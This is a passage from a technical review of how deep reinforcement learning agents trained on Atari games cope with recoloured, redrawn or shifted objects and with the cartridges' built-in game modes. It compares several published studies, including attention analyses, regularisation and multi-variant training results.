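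Both studies took their C51 agents from the same public collection, but the agents scored 379 on the original game in the study without sticky actions and 41 in the study with them. Unless the studies picked different versions from the collection, most of that gap must come from how they tested the agents. A C51 agent that scores only 41 on the original game has little room to get worse, so its results on the variations are hard to interpret.

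DQN's improvement with red bricks, from 177 to 277, is also odd. The confidence intervals don't overlap this time, but they are probably too narrow because the test games had no sticky actions. A small change in the picture may have led the agent into a higher-scoring sequence of moves by chance.

In both studies, recolouring the paddle and ball reduced agents' performance far more than recolouring the bricks did. Agents whose input shows every object as a plain white box largely avoided this drop.

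### Attention to the bricks

The recolouring tests imply that agents trained by different algorithms rely on different parts of the picture. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this directly and followed it through training. They compared DQN, PPO, A2C and QR-DQN, training ten agents with each algorithm and using the same network design for all of them. A2C is a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update the network in step, and QR-DQN, like C51, predicts a spread of returns.

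"Attention" here means the share of a network's output that can be traced back to an object's pixels. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the relevance of a unit among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed, so that the total stays the same. Beylier and colleagues did this in two stages. They first found the units in the 512-unit layer that together accounted for 90% of the output, and then traced each of these back to the pixels of the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. An object's attention value is

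h(object) = average over images of Σₖ (relevance of unit k to the output × relevance of the object to unit k)

Every measurement used the same 50 images, so any change in the value comes from a change in the network. Because the bricks cover many more pixels than the ball, comparisons between algorithms are safer than conclusions drawn from the absolute values.

With all four algorithms, the agents' attention first moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably risen. Attention to the bricks later rose again to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. This difference could not have been inferred from the final scores, which were about 400 points for QR-DQN, A2C and PPO and about 200 for DQN.

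To check whether these differences affected play, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and tested every agent after each million training steps. They measured the relative change in reward over ten games, where −1 means a complete loss of reward. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, and found no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN were therefore sensitive to the colour of the bricks in particular, rather than to any colour change of that size.

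A further experiment suggests that one cause is the replay buffer, in which DQN and QR-DQN store past experience and from which they draw samples for training. A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. A large buffer lets an agent train many times on rare events, such as an unusual arrangement of bricks. Beylier and colleagues varied the buffer from 100 stored steps to a million, with three agents for each size. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the cause. Still, this experiment is better evidence than the comparison between algorithms, which differ in many ways at once.

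Attention to the bricks is reasonable in a DQN agent, because the agent has to predict its future score, which depends on which bricks are left. A2C and PPO agents also estimate their future score, from the same 512-unit layer, but with much less attention to the bricks. The weakness of the DQN agents was that their estimates depended on the bricks' colour as well as their arrangement.

The results for DQN conflict with those of the two recolouring studies, in which red bricks did not harm DQN. The agents were trained with different code, and the colours may also have differed, since Beylier and colleagues don't name the colours they used. Results for other algorithms that train from a replay buffer are mixed. In the tests by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, i-DQN lost 60% of its lead over random play when the bricks turned red, while M-DQN lost only 8%. An agent's sensitivity to brick colour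 seems to depend on how it was set up and trained, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict it.

The attention values also help explain why PPO's results differ between studies. Beylier and colleagues found PPO robust, but they recoloured only the bricks, the score and the wall, which receive little attention from PPO agents. When Blüml, Tatai and colleagues recoloured the ball and paddle, PPO lost 99% of its lead over random play, the largest loss of the six algorithms.

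## Boxing, Freeway, River Raid, Amidar and Space Invaders: recoloured, redrawn and shifted objects

In Breakout, recolouring the bricks harmed agents much less than recolouring the paddle and ball. Results from other games only partly support the natural guess that a visual change matters when it affects an object that guides the agent's next move. In the maze game Amidar, for example, DQN agents fail when their own character changes shape, while i-DQN agents cope with that but fail when the enemies change.

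Most of the numbers come from the two 2025 studies that also tested Breakout. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used agents trained for 200 million frames, and Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues used agents trained for 40 million. The table gives both studies' results with sticky actions, so the main known difference between the studies is training length, although the PPO agents may also have had different networks. Each cell shows the score on the original game, then the zero-shot score on the variation. A dash means the study reports no score.

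| Game and change | Training frames | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 200M | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 40M | 88 → 0 | 74 → −2 | 93 → 9 | – | – | 92 → 1 |
| Freeway, black cars | 200M | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 |
| Freeway, black cars | 40M | 26 → 12 | 33 → 21 | 31 → 23 | – | – | 33 → 24 |
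| River Raid, colour change 01 | 200M | 14,030 → 439 | – | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |
| River Raid, colour set 2 | 40M | 9,423 → 245 | – | 7,888 → 414 | – | – | 8,401 → 898 |
| River Raid, colour set 3 | 40M | 9,423 → 260 | – | 7,888 → 494 | – | – | 8,401 → 835 |
| River Raid, colour set 4 | 40M | 9,423 → 6,350 | – | 7,888 → 5,542 | – | – | 8,401 → 5,136 |
| Amidar, player becomes paint roller | 200M | 867 → 71 | – | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 666 → 529 | 1,481 → 160 |
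| Amidar, player becomes paint roller | 40M | 431 → 60 | – | 566 → 163 | – | – | 750 → 92 |
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 200M | 867 → 480 | – | 1,052 → 1,313 | 1,215 → 1,122 | 666 → 70 | 1,481 → 708 |
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 40M | 431 → 425 | – | 566 → 555 | – | – | 750 → 676 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 200M | 4,173 → 1,314 | – | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 3,225 → 3,853 | 6,183 → 2,863 |
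| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 40M | 1,054 → 1,002 | – | 745 → 695 | – | – | 2,163 → 1,539 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 200M | 4,173 → 475 | – | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 40M | 1,054 → 606 | – | 745 → 677 | – | – | 2,163 → 812 |
| StarGunner, mountains removed | 200M | 59,269 → 50,838 | 31,894 → 24,688 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 55,411 → 9,726 | 63,181 → 58,931 |

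### Recoloured objects

Boxing shows two boxers from above, with the player's normally white and the opponent's black. The score is the player's hits minus the opponent's, and 100 hits win by knockout. With the player's boxer recoloured red, all six algorithms fell from scores between 77 and 99 to slightly below zero. Random play scores about 1, so the agents kept none of their skill. IMPALA had kept about a quarter of its Breakout score with a red paddle and ball, but in Boxing it did as badly as the rest. The score alone isn't enough to tell how the agents failed, because it can be near zero after an even fight or after one in which hardly any punches land.

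Black cars in Freeway lowered scores much less. Among the agents trained for 200 million frames, the loss ranged from 15% for IMPALA to 63% for DQN. With black cars, PPO scored 24.6 in the first HackAtari study, which reports 10 million frames of training, 23 after 40 million and 25 after 200 million. Longer training on the usual colours therefore had little effect on the weakness. Black cars are no harder to avoid than the usual ones, since the PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained with them scored 32.7.

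The Freeway scores may still overstate how well the agents avoid black cars. A collision only pushes the chicken back, so an agent that ignored the traffic and always walked forwards would get across fairly often. Random play scores 0 because it keeps changing direction, so it doesn't show how such an agent would do. Neither 2025 study reports a score for constant walking, so it is unclear how much of PPO's 25 comes from dodging cars.

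In River Raid, the player flies a jet up a river, shooting targets and avoiding the banks. HackAtari has three preset colour schemes that, according to its *Modifications* page, recolour everything in the game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues call their three schemes colour sets 2, 3 and 4. Their agents kept 3% to 11% of their original scores under sets 2 and 3, and 61% to 70% under set 4. The agents trained for 200 million frames were tested only on scheme 01 in HackAtari, which is probably the same as set 2, and kept 4% or less.

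Even these small percentages overstate how well the agents played. On the two harmful colour sets, every agent scored well below the roughly 1,500 points that random play earns in River Raid. Random play ignores the screen, so changing the colours doesn't affect its score.

### Redrawn objects

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player moves along the lines of a grid and avoids the enemies that patrol it. HackAtari can replace the player's human figure with a paint roller or turn all the enemies into pigs without changing the rules.

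With the paint roller, DQN lost 92% of its lead over random play, M-DQN 89%, IMPALA 83% and PPO 74%. i-DQN lost only 21%, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap, so it may have lost nothing. With pigs as enemies, i-DQN's score fell from 666 to 70, while DQN's and M-DQN's scores fell by about half. IMPALA's score barely changed, and PPO's rose from 1,052 to 1,313. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues don't comment on the reversal.

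One possible reason is that some agents had already seen the new sprites. Both sprites come from the cartridge, so the original game presumably shows them at some point, and an agent that got that far in training would have learned to handle them. Neither study reports how far the agents got. If they met paint rollers or pigs during training, the Amidar results partly reflect memory of a later stage.

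Changing a sprite can also change a game's rules. In Asterix, changing the character to Obelix raises random play's score more than ninefold. Random play can't benefit from a new picture, so the edit must also change how the game awards points or how dangerous it is. IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 and DQN's fell from 10,212 to 3,812, but these changes are weak evidence of how agents respond to a new appearance. In Amidar, random play scores between 1 and 2 on all three versions, so the same check shows no sign of a rule change.

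### Shifted and missing objects

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind three shields. HackAtari moves the shields one or three pixels to the right. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues say people often don't notice the change. Shrinking the image for the network reduces these shifts to about 0.5 and 1.6 pixels.

Among the agents trained for 200 million frames, DQN lost 70% of its lead over random play when the shields moved by one pixel, and 91% when they moved by three. M-DQN lost 55% and 89%. i-DQN coped with a one-pixel shift but lost 70% with a three-pixel shift. PPO and IMPALA showed no clear loss in either case, as the confidence intervals for their original and modified scores overlap. IMPALA's intervals are very wide, and its original score could plausibly lie between 5,439 and 19,878.

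The main results of Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, which leave out sticky actions, look different. DQN scored 1,035 on the original game, 1,051 with the shields moved by one pixel and 843 with them moved by three. PPO's score rose from 543 to 706 with the one-pixel shift and to 579 with the three-pixel shift. Most of the disagreement disappears when the same agents play with sticky actions. The three-pixel shift then lowers DQN's score from 1,054 to 606 and M-DQN's from 2,163 to 812. The scores without sticky actions may therefore be partly due to luck, like DQN's gain with red bricks in Breakout.

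Training length probably explains much of the rest. On the original game, M-DQN scored 6,183 after 200 million frames and 2,163 after 40 million. With the shields moved by three pixels, it scored 820 and 812, so the longer training brought almost no benefit. Similarly, in Amidar, DQN scored 867 after the longer training and 431 after the shorter on the original game, but 480 and 425 with pigs as enemies. What DQN and M-DQN learned late in training seems to have depended on the exact look and layout of the screen. This is an inference from separately published agents, and PPO's results in Amidar don't fit it, because its advantage from longer training remained with pigs as enemies.

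Moving the shields can affect play as well as appearance, because they stop shots. An agent that had learned to fire from a fixed spot just beside a shield would hit the shield instead.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested other changes of position, with mixed results:

- In Boxing, they swapped the two boxers' positions without changing their colours. IMPALA still scored 94, while DQN, PPO, i-DQN and M-DQN dropped to between 46 and 67 and C51 to −16.
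- In Bowling, they moved the player slightly towards the pins, and no algorithm's score changed by more than six points.
- In Fishing Derby, they exchanged the fish on the player's side with those on the opponent's. DQN, C51, PPO and M-DQN dropped from positive scores to between −84 and −98, while IMPALA fell only from 34 to 27 and i-DQN from 32 to 20.

IMPALA's larger network may help it handle changes of position, since it lost little or no performance in all three of these tests. But the network did not help it handle a red boxer or a paint roller.

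The last case removes the mountains along the bottom of the screen in StarGunner, a space shooter. The study's description of the game doesn't mention them as targets or obstacles. Without them, i-DQN's score fell from 55,411 to 9,726. The other algorithms' scores fell much less, and IMPALA's didn't fall at all. PPO's score fell from 29,288 to 15,781, but the confidence intervals overlap.

A second StarGunner variation leaves the mountains visible but stops them from moving as the player flies. i-DQN still scored 53,965, so its policy depended on the mountains being on the screen but not on their motion. Its filters may have detected the player or the enemies partly by their contrast with the mountains, or an empty strip at the bottom of the screen may have produced responses that the later layers had never received in training.

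### Brightness and the role of the object

A rough comparison counts against the simplest explanation for the unequal results, that larger changes in brightness cause larger losses. DQN lost 70% of its lead over random play when the shields were moved by one pixel, which alters only their edges, but 14% when StarGunner's mountains were removed, which alters a whole band of the screen. An exact test is impossible without numbers for the new colours.

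*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) found a similar pattern with agents in simulated houses. After changes to the lighting, sky, surfaces and other objects, PPO succeeded in 37% of runs when the goal object looked the same as in training and in 17% when it had changed too. The new goal object alone shifted the image's colours by at most 1.2 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, while new surfaces shifted them by between 8 and 71. When PPO processed images with DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of pictures, changing the goal object lowered its success rate only from 66% to 63%.

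These results favour the explanation suggested by Breakout, that an object's role matters more than the number of changed pixels. Boxing fits this well, because a player who can't locate their own boxer can't do anything useful. The paint roller in Amidar also fits, for every algorithm except i-DQN. In Freeway, the cars matter less than the chicken, because walking forwards earns points even without dodging.

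However, an object's role in the rules is only a rough guide to what a network uses, because that depends on which cues happened to predict reward during training. i-DQN collapsed without the mountains in StarGunner, which have no obvious role in the game, but kept most of its Amidar score with an unfamiliar player character.

### Confusion with another object or the background

A new colour can also make an object resemble something else. In Boxing, the white boxer is lighter than the medium green floor of the ring and the black boxer is darker, so an agent that sees only grey could tell them apart by this difference. Pure red, with a brightness of 76, is probably darker than the floor. If so, recolouring the player red turns it from a light patch into a dark one, like the opponent. A filter that responds positively to a light patch on a darker floor responds negatively to a dark patch on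 a lighter floor, and the network's layers pass on only positive responses. The agent could then fail to detect its own boxer or treat it as a second opponent.

This explanation is an inference. The red might instead nearly match the floor in greyscale, making the player almost invisible and preventing any policy from doing well. Training new agents with a red boxer would show which explanation is right, but neither study did this. Freeway is the only recoloured game in the table with such a control.

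Freeway may also have been easier because its cars have ten different colours. An agent must learn to avoid cars in a range of shades during training, so black differs less from what it has already seen. The player in Boxing has the same shade in every training frame. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could train agents on a version of Freeway with only white cars and then change the cars to black.

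In River Raid, the colour of the river and its banks probably caused the drop in score. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues also trained PPO on object-masked input, which blanks out the background but keeps the objects' colours. Those agents kept 96% of their score on colour set 2, where the ordinary PPO agents kept 5%. In Freeway with black cars, masking made no such difference, and those agents kept 71% of their score, so the drop there evidently came from the cars' new colour.

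An agent that steers by the edge between river and bank would fly into the bank if a new colour scheme swapped which side is lighter. That would explain why agents scored below random play on two colour sets and did fairly well on the third, if the third kept the original order of light and dark. However, the low scores could also come from agents that stopped firing, since such an agent would score less than one pressing buttons at random. The grey values of the three colour sets would be easy to measure and would show whether the order changes.

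Confusion between objects is easier to observe in a program that keeps an explicit list of them. *AXIOM* (2025) describes such a program, which learns small arcade games by modelling how each object moves and interacts. Its score often dropped when the researchers recoloured the sprites, and they suggest that it at first treated the recoloured sprites as new objects. It then recovered quickly as it matched them to the behaviour it had already learned. Letting it identify objects by shape when the colours changed prevented the drop in some games, but not in those where a reward and an obstacle have the same shape and differ only in colour. AXIOM could recover because it kept learning during the test, which an agent in a zero-shot test can't do.

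### Colour and shape in a maze

Differences between training runs are the hardest explanation to check in Atari, because few studies train more than a handful of agents per game. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used a much simpler game, a small maze, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

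They started from a result by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agents usually went to the gem, so they seemed to prefer colour over shape. This behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designer didn't intend.

The original test had a flaw that could also affect Atari experiments. The software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. The researchers therefore drew new objects in pure colours and used a fixed maze size of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends. This cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40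 minutes.

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one in the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random agent 96, so they could distinguish an agent with an unexpected goal from one that could no longer navigate. Because agents sometimes step on one object on the way to the other, they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

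With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents again preferred the gem. With a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, even though all had been trained with the same procedure. Most agents in each group still navigated well.

The agents' input explains much of this. Unlike most Atari agents, they received the image in colour, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line using either grid, and nothing in training favoured one over the other. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training and a red line is invisible, so an agent that relied on that grid would go to a green line but miss a red one. An apparent preference for a colour or a shape could reflect which grid the agent had learned to use.

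The first 100 agents trained against textured backgrounds, which weren't spread evenly over the three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines gave different results. They trained 100 more agents on a plain black background, and the results for the two colours were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

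The grid only partly explains the agents' choices. If it determined them entirely, an agent's choice between a red and a green line would fully predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but the first choice accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, a combination that a simple choice of grid can't produce.

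Another 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A different agent did worse than random play when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A researcher who trained only three agents would almost certainly have missed both behaviours.

Atari agents that receive greyscale images can't tell red from green by hue, but they can still find an object by its brightness, its contrast with the background, its outline or its usual position. If the agents in DQN's Amidar runs learned to rely on one cue and those in i-DQN's runs on another, the opposite results for paint rollers and pigs need not come from a difference between the algorithms.

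Three runs can easily mislead. If each run were equally likely to settle on either of two cues, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and the agreement would look like a property of the algorithm. The risk is greater if the three results come from a single trained network. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues describe their three seeds as evaluation seeds in one place and as three trained agents in another, so it is unclear how many separate training runs produced the scores for the networks they downloaded.

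Training many more agents on one Atari game would take a lot of computation but would be possible. Each PPO agent took four to six hours to train, so a hundred would need 400 to 600 hours of processor time. The study spent 500 to 700 hours training about 120 PPO agents across all its games.

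## Variants built into the original cartridges

Many Atari cartridges contain game variants that the original programmers wrote to entertain human players, decades before anyone trained a deep network on the games. A sceptic could suspect the researchers who made the boxer red and moved the shields of picking changes that make agents fail, since they knew how pixel agents work, but the original programmers could not have done this.

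### Modes and difficulty switches

The Atari 2600 has a select button and difficulty switches. On many cartridges, the button chooses between versions of the game, called modes. The switches usually make the game harder. The ALE offered only the default settings until 2017, when its developers added the others. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare and Machado (2017) pointed out that agents had so far "all been playing the easiest levels" and suggested training an agent on one mode and testing it on the rest.

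Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) published the first results on these variants in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They counted 414 combinations of mode and difficulty in 48 games, and argued that the combinations are free of experimenter's bias. This is true of their design, but researchers still choose which ones to test. Farebrother and colleagues used 13 variants of four games, including the defaults. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, left less to choice by using all 72 variants of three games.

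The programmers wanted to challenge players, so most settings change the rules, and many change the picture as well:

| Game and setting | Change in appearance | Change in play |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, difficulty 1 | None | A collision sends the chicken back to the start instead of back one lane |
| Freeway, mode 1 | Buses appear and some lanes hold more vehicles | All vehicles are faster |
| Freeway, mode 4 | None | Some cars speed up and slow down |
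| Hero, modes 1 and 2 | Different mazes | The game starts at a later, harder level |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks are invisible except for a brief flash after a hit | None |
| Breakout, difficulty 1 | The paddle is a quarter narrower | The ball is easier to miss |
| Space Invaders, difficulty 1 | The player's cannon is wider | The cannon is easier to hit |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The shields move from side to side | The shields are harder to use |
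| Space Invaders, mode 9 | The aliens are invisible until the player hits one | Probably moving shields as well |

Two entries are partly inferred. Farebrother and colleagues mention only the invisible aliens in Space Invaders' mode 9, but Rusu and colleagues' numbering implies that mode 8 has invisible aliens alone and mode 9 adds moving shields. Farebrother and colleagues also describe Freeway's mode 4 both as nearly identical to mode 1 and as having the same sprites as the default, and the second description fits the scores better.

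### DQN outside the default game

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on each default game for 50 million frames, then tested it zero-shot on the other variants. They used sticky actions, five training runs and 100 test episodes per run. For comparison, they trained new agents on each variant for the same number of frames. They also recorded the best score an agent can get by repeating a single action.

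| Variant | Default game | Zero-shot on variant | Trained on variant | One repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Hero, mode 2 | 9,034 | 34 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | 699 | 259 | 754 | 193 |
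| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 699 | 140 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | 699 | 179 | 518 | 175 |

The zero-shot agents clearly beat a single repeated action only in Freeway's mode 4 and in Breakout. In Freeway's mode 1 they did much worse than a player who holds the joystick up. They must often have stopped or turned back, not just failed to dodge the extra traffic, because an agent that kept walking would have scored about 5.

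In Freeway, repeatedly walking straight up earns about 23 points in the default game and presumably about the same with black cars, since colour shouldn't affect how often cars hit the chicken. When the cars turned black, PPO's lead over this baseline fell from about 8 points to at most 2, and DQN scored well below it. The colour change removed most of these agents' skill at dodging, even though PPO's score fell only modestly.

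In Hero, the player explores a series of mazes to rescue trapped miners. Agents trained on the default game reached level 3 and sometimes level 4. Mode 1 starts at level 5, which adds few new mechanics, yet the agents scored almost nothing. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorised routes. But the agents had also never seen the level 5 maze, so they could equally have failed because it looked unfamiliar.

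The best evidence of overfitting comes from tests that Farebrother and colleagues ran on the other variants every 500,000 frames during training. In Freeway's mode 1, at both difficulty settings, scores rose and then fell as training on the default game went on. In mode 4 they levelled off. These tests followed the same networks over time, unlike the comparison between agents trained for 40 million and 200 million frames, and the networks got worse at one version of the game while they specialised in another. Scores in the other three games did not rise and fall as clearly.

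### Dropout and L2 regularisation

Regularisation methods discourage a network from fitting incidental details of its training data. Farebrother and colleagues combined two of them, L2 regularisation and dropout. L2 regularisation favours small weights by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the error that training minimises, where θ is the network's weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't rely on just a few of them. They set λ to 0.0001 and dropped 5% of the units in the filter layers and 10% in the next layer.

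Both methods make learning slower. After 50 million frames, the regularised agents scored 25.9 instead of 31.4 on default Freeway and 34.1 instead of 72.5 on default Breakout. The next table shows how they did on the variants, and what happened when the researchers trained the ordinary and regularised networks for another 50 million frames on each variant:

| Variant | Zero-shot, ordinary → regularised | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, regularised | New agent, 50M frames | New agent, 100M frames |
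|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | 0.2 → 5.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 0.1 → 4.4 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | 15.8 → 20.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 82 → 117 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 | 5,027 |
| Hero, mode 2 | 34 → 30 | 93 | 211 | 326 | 324 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | 43.4 → 31.0 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | 259 → 456 | 926 | 1,034 | 754 | 980 |
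| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 140 → 146 | 799 | 920 | 699 | 907 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | 179 → 290 | 574 | 583 | 518 | 568 |

The zero-shot gains are modest. In Freeway's mode 1, the regularised agents beat new agents trained on that mode but only matched a player who holds the joystick up. The gain in mode 4 is more convincing, because 20.6 points is far above the 7.5 earned by repeating one action. However, the researchers chose the regularisation settings on Freeway, partly based on agents' evaluation performance, so the Freeway results may somewhat overstate the gains. When the bricks disappeared in Breakout, regularised agents kept 91% of their default score and ordinary agents kept 60%, but the regularised agents still scored lower because their default score was less than half as high.

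Regularisation helped more when the networks were fine-tuned. The regularised networks then scored higher than the ordinary ones on all nine variants, and higher than agents trained from scratch for 50 million frames on eight. They also beat agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames on six, which is a fairer comparison because the regularised networks had already trained on the default game.

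Farebrother and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from better visual features, by keeping only the regularised network's filters and resetting the later layers. In Freeway's mode 1, these networks scored 0.7 after fine-tuning, compared with 25.4 for networks that kept all their weights, so the useful weights were evidently in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the old weights help in this mode by making the agent tend to walk up, so that it finds the rare rewards sooner. In Breakout, networks that kept only the filters scored 63.7, no better than new ones. In Space Invaders' mode 1, they scored 998, compared with 754 for new agents, so reusable filters may have helped there.

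### Which design changes matter

Rusu and colleagues treated each cartridge as a ready-made factorial experiment, which covers every combination of several changes. Space Invaders has five on/off settings, which give 32 variants. Breakout combines two paddle widths, three sets of rules and four extras for 24 variants. Freeway combines two penalties, four traffic densities and two speed settings for 16 variants.

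They used Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that combines several improvements and predicts a spread of returns. For each variant they trained agents for 200 million frames, tried a range of training settings, and averaged the best three results. They then tested the agents from the default game on all the other variants. The table shows what happened when only one factor changed:

| Single change | Default game | Zero-shot on variant | Trained on variant |
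|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, wider cannon | 2,168 | 106 | 1,939 |
| Space Invaders, faster bombs | 2,168 | 260 | 1,783 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 2,168 | 278 | 838 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 2,168 | 427 | 1,656 |
| Space Invaders, zigzagging bombs | 2,168 | 1,243 | 2,250 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 265 | 22 | 247 |
| Breakout, narrower paddle | 265 | 86 | 156 |
| Breakout, ball passes through bricks | 265 | 317 | 386 |
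| Freeway, denser and faster traffic | 33.1 | 0.4 | 25.8 |
| Freeway, varying speeds | 33.1 | 18.3 | 33.3 |
| Freeway, collisions send chicken to start | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.1 |

Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to compare the factors across all combinations. This method divides the differences between scores into parts due to each factor, parts due to interactions, and leftover noise. Two changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The strongest factors for zero-shot scores were cannon width in Space Invaders, the rules in Breakout and traffic density in Freeway. Only zigzagging bombs had no statistically significant effect. A factor can also rank high by raising scores, as the rule that lets the ball pass through bricks did.

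Rusu and colleagues found significant interactions in all three games and concluded that combined changes create distinct tasks. Part of this effect probably arises because they analysed raw scores, which can't fall below zero. The wider cannon lowers the score by about 2,060 points and the faster bombs by about 1,910. If these losses added up, an agent facing both would score about −1,800, but it scored 17. Some interaction was therefore unavoidable, whatever the agents had learned.

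### Separating appearance from rules

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, classifies Atari modes as tests of adaptation to new rules or tasks, separate from transfer to a new appearance. This is reasonable for most modes, but Breakout's invisible bricks are almost purely a visual change, since the ball, paddle and rules stay the same. The change barely affects how well agents can learn to play, as those trained with invisible bricks scored 247 and those trained with visible bricks scored 265. But when agents trained on the default game played with invisible bricks, they scored only 22, a drop of over 90%.

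Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agents lost only 40% of their score in the same mode. They had trained for a quarter as long and scored much less to begin with, so they may have depended less on the wall. A network that predicts future scores may treat an empty wall as a late stage of the game that the agent rarely reached.

The wider cannon in Space Invaders looks different and is easier to hit. Agents trained with it scored 1,939, so the added danger lowers a well-adapted agent's score by only about a tenth. Agents trained with the normal cannon fell to 106 when given the wider one, and the rest of that drop is a failure to transfer. If they had recognised the cannon but dodged too narrowly, they should still have shot some aliens. But they scored less than the 181 points earned by repeating one action in a variant with both the wide cannon and moving shields. As with the red boxer, the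 agents may no longer have recognised the object they controlled.

Faster bombs hurt performance almost as much, though no sprite changed. A faster bomb moves further between the four stacked images, so changing its speed also changes the agent's input. A zero-shot score therefore can't show whether the agent misread the bombs or read them correctly and reacted too late.

### Training on several variants

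Rusu and colleagues also fine-tuned the default agents for 10 million frames on each variant. With the wider cannon, the agents' score rose from 106 to 1,499, while new agents reached 315 in the same number of frames. In denser Freeway traffic, it rose from 0.4 to 23.6, compared with 5.9 for new agents. By contrast, Gamrian and Goldberg's fine-tuned A3C agents learned no faster than new ones. Better training settings may explain part of the gain, because another 10 million frames on the default game raised the Space Invaders score from 2,168 to 33,090.

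Agents trained on another variant often transferred better than those trained on the default game. In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues trained single IMPALA agents on several variants of a game at once. With the total amount of training data fixed, agents trained on more variants did better on unseen ones, and the advantage could persist even after 200 million frames of fine-tuning. This is likely because relying on a cue that works in only one variant earns less reward when the variants keep changing.

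Taiga and colleagues also found that larger networks became critical as the number of training variants grew. A larger network trained on only one version can still fail, as IMPALA did with the red boxer.

More recent work uses the modes to study continual learning, in which an agent learns one task after another. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) introduced sequences of Space Invaders and Freeway modes that *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO on ten Space Invaders modes and seven Freeway modes in turn, for a million steps each. Networks that carried their weights from one mode to the next learned much faster than those that started from scratch on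 each mode.

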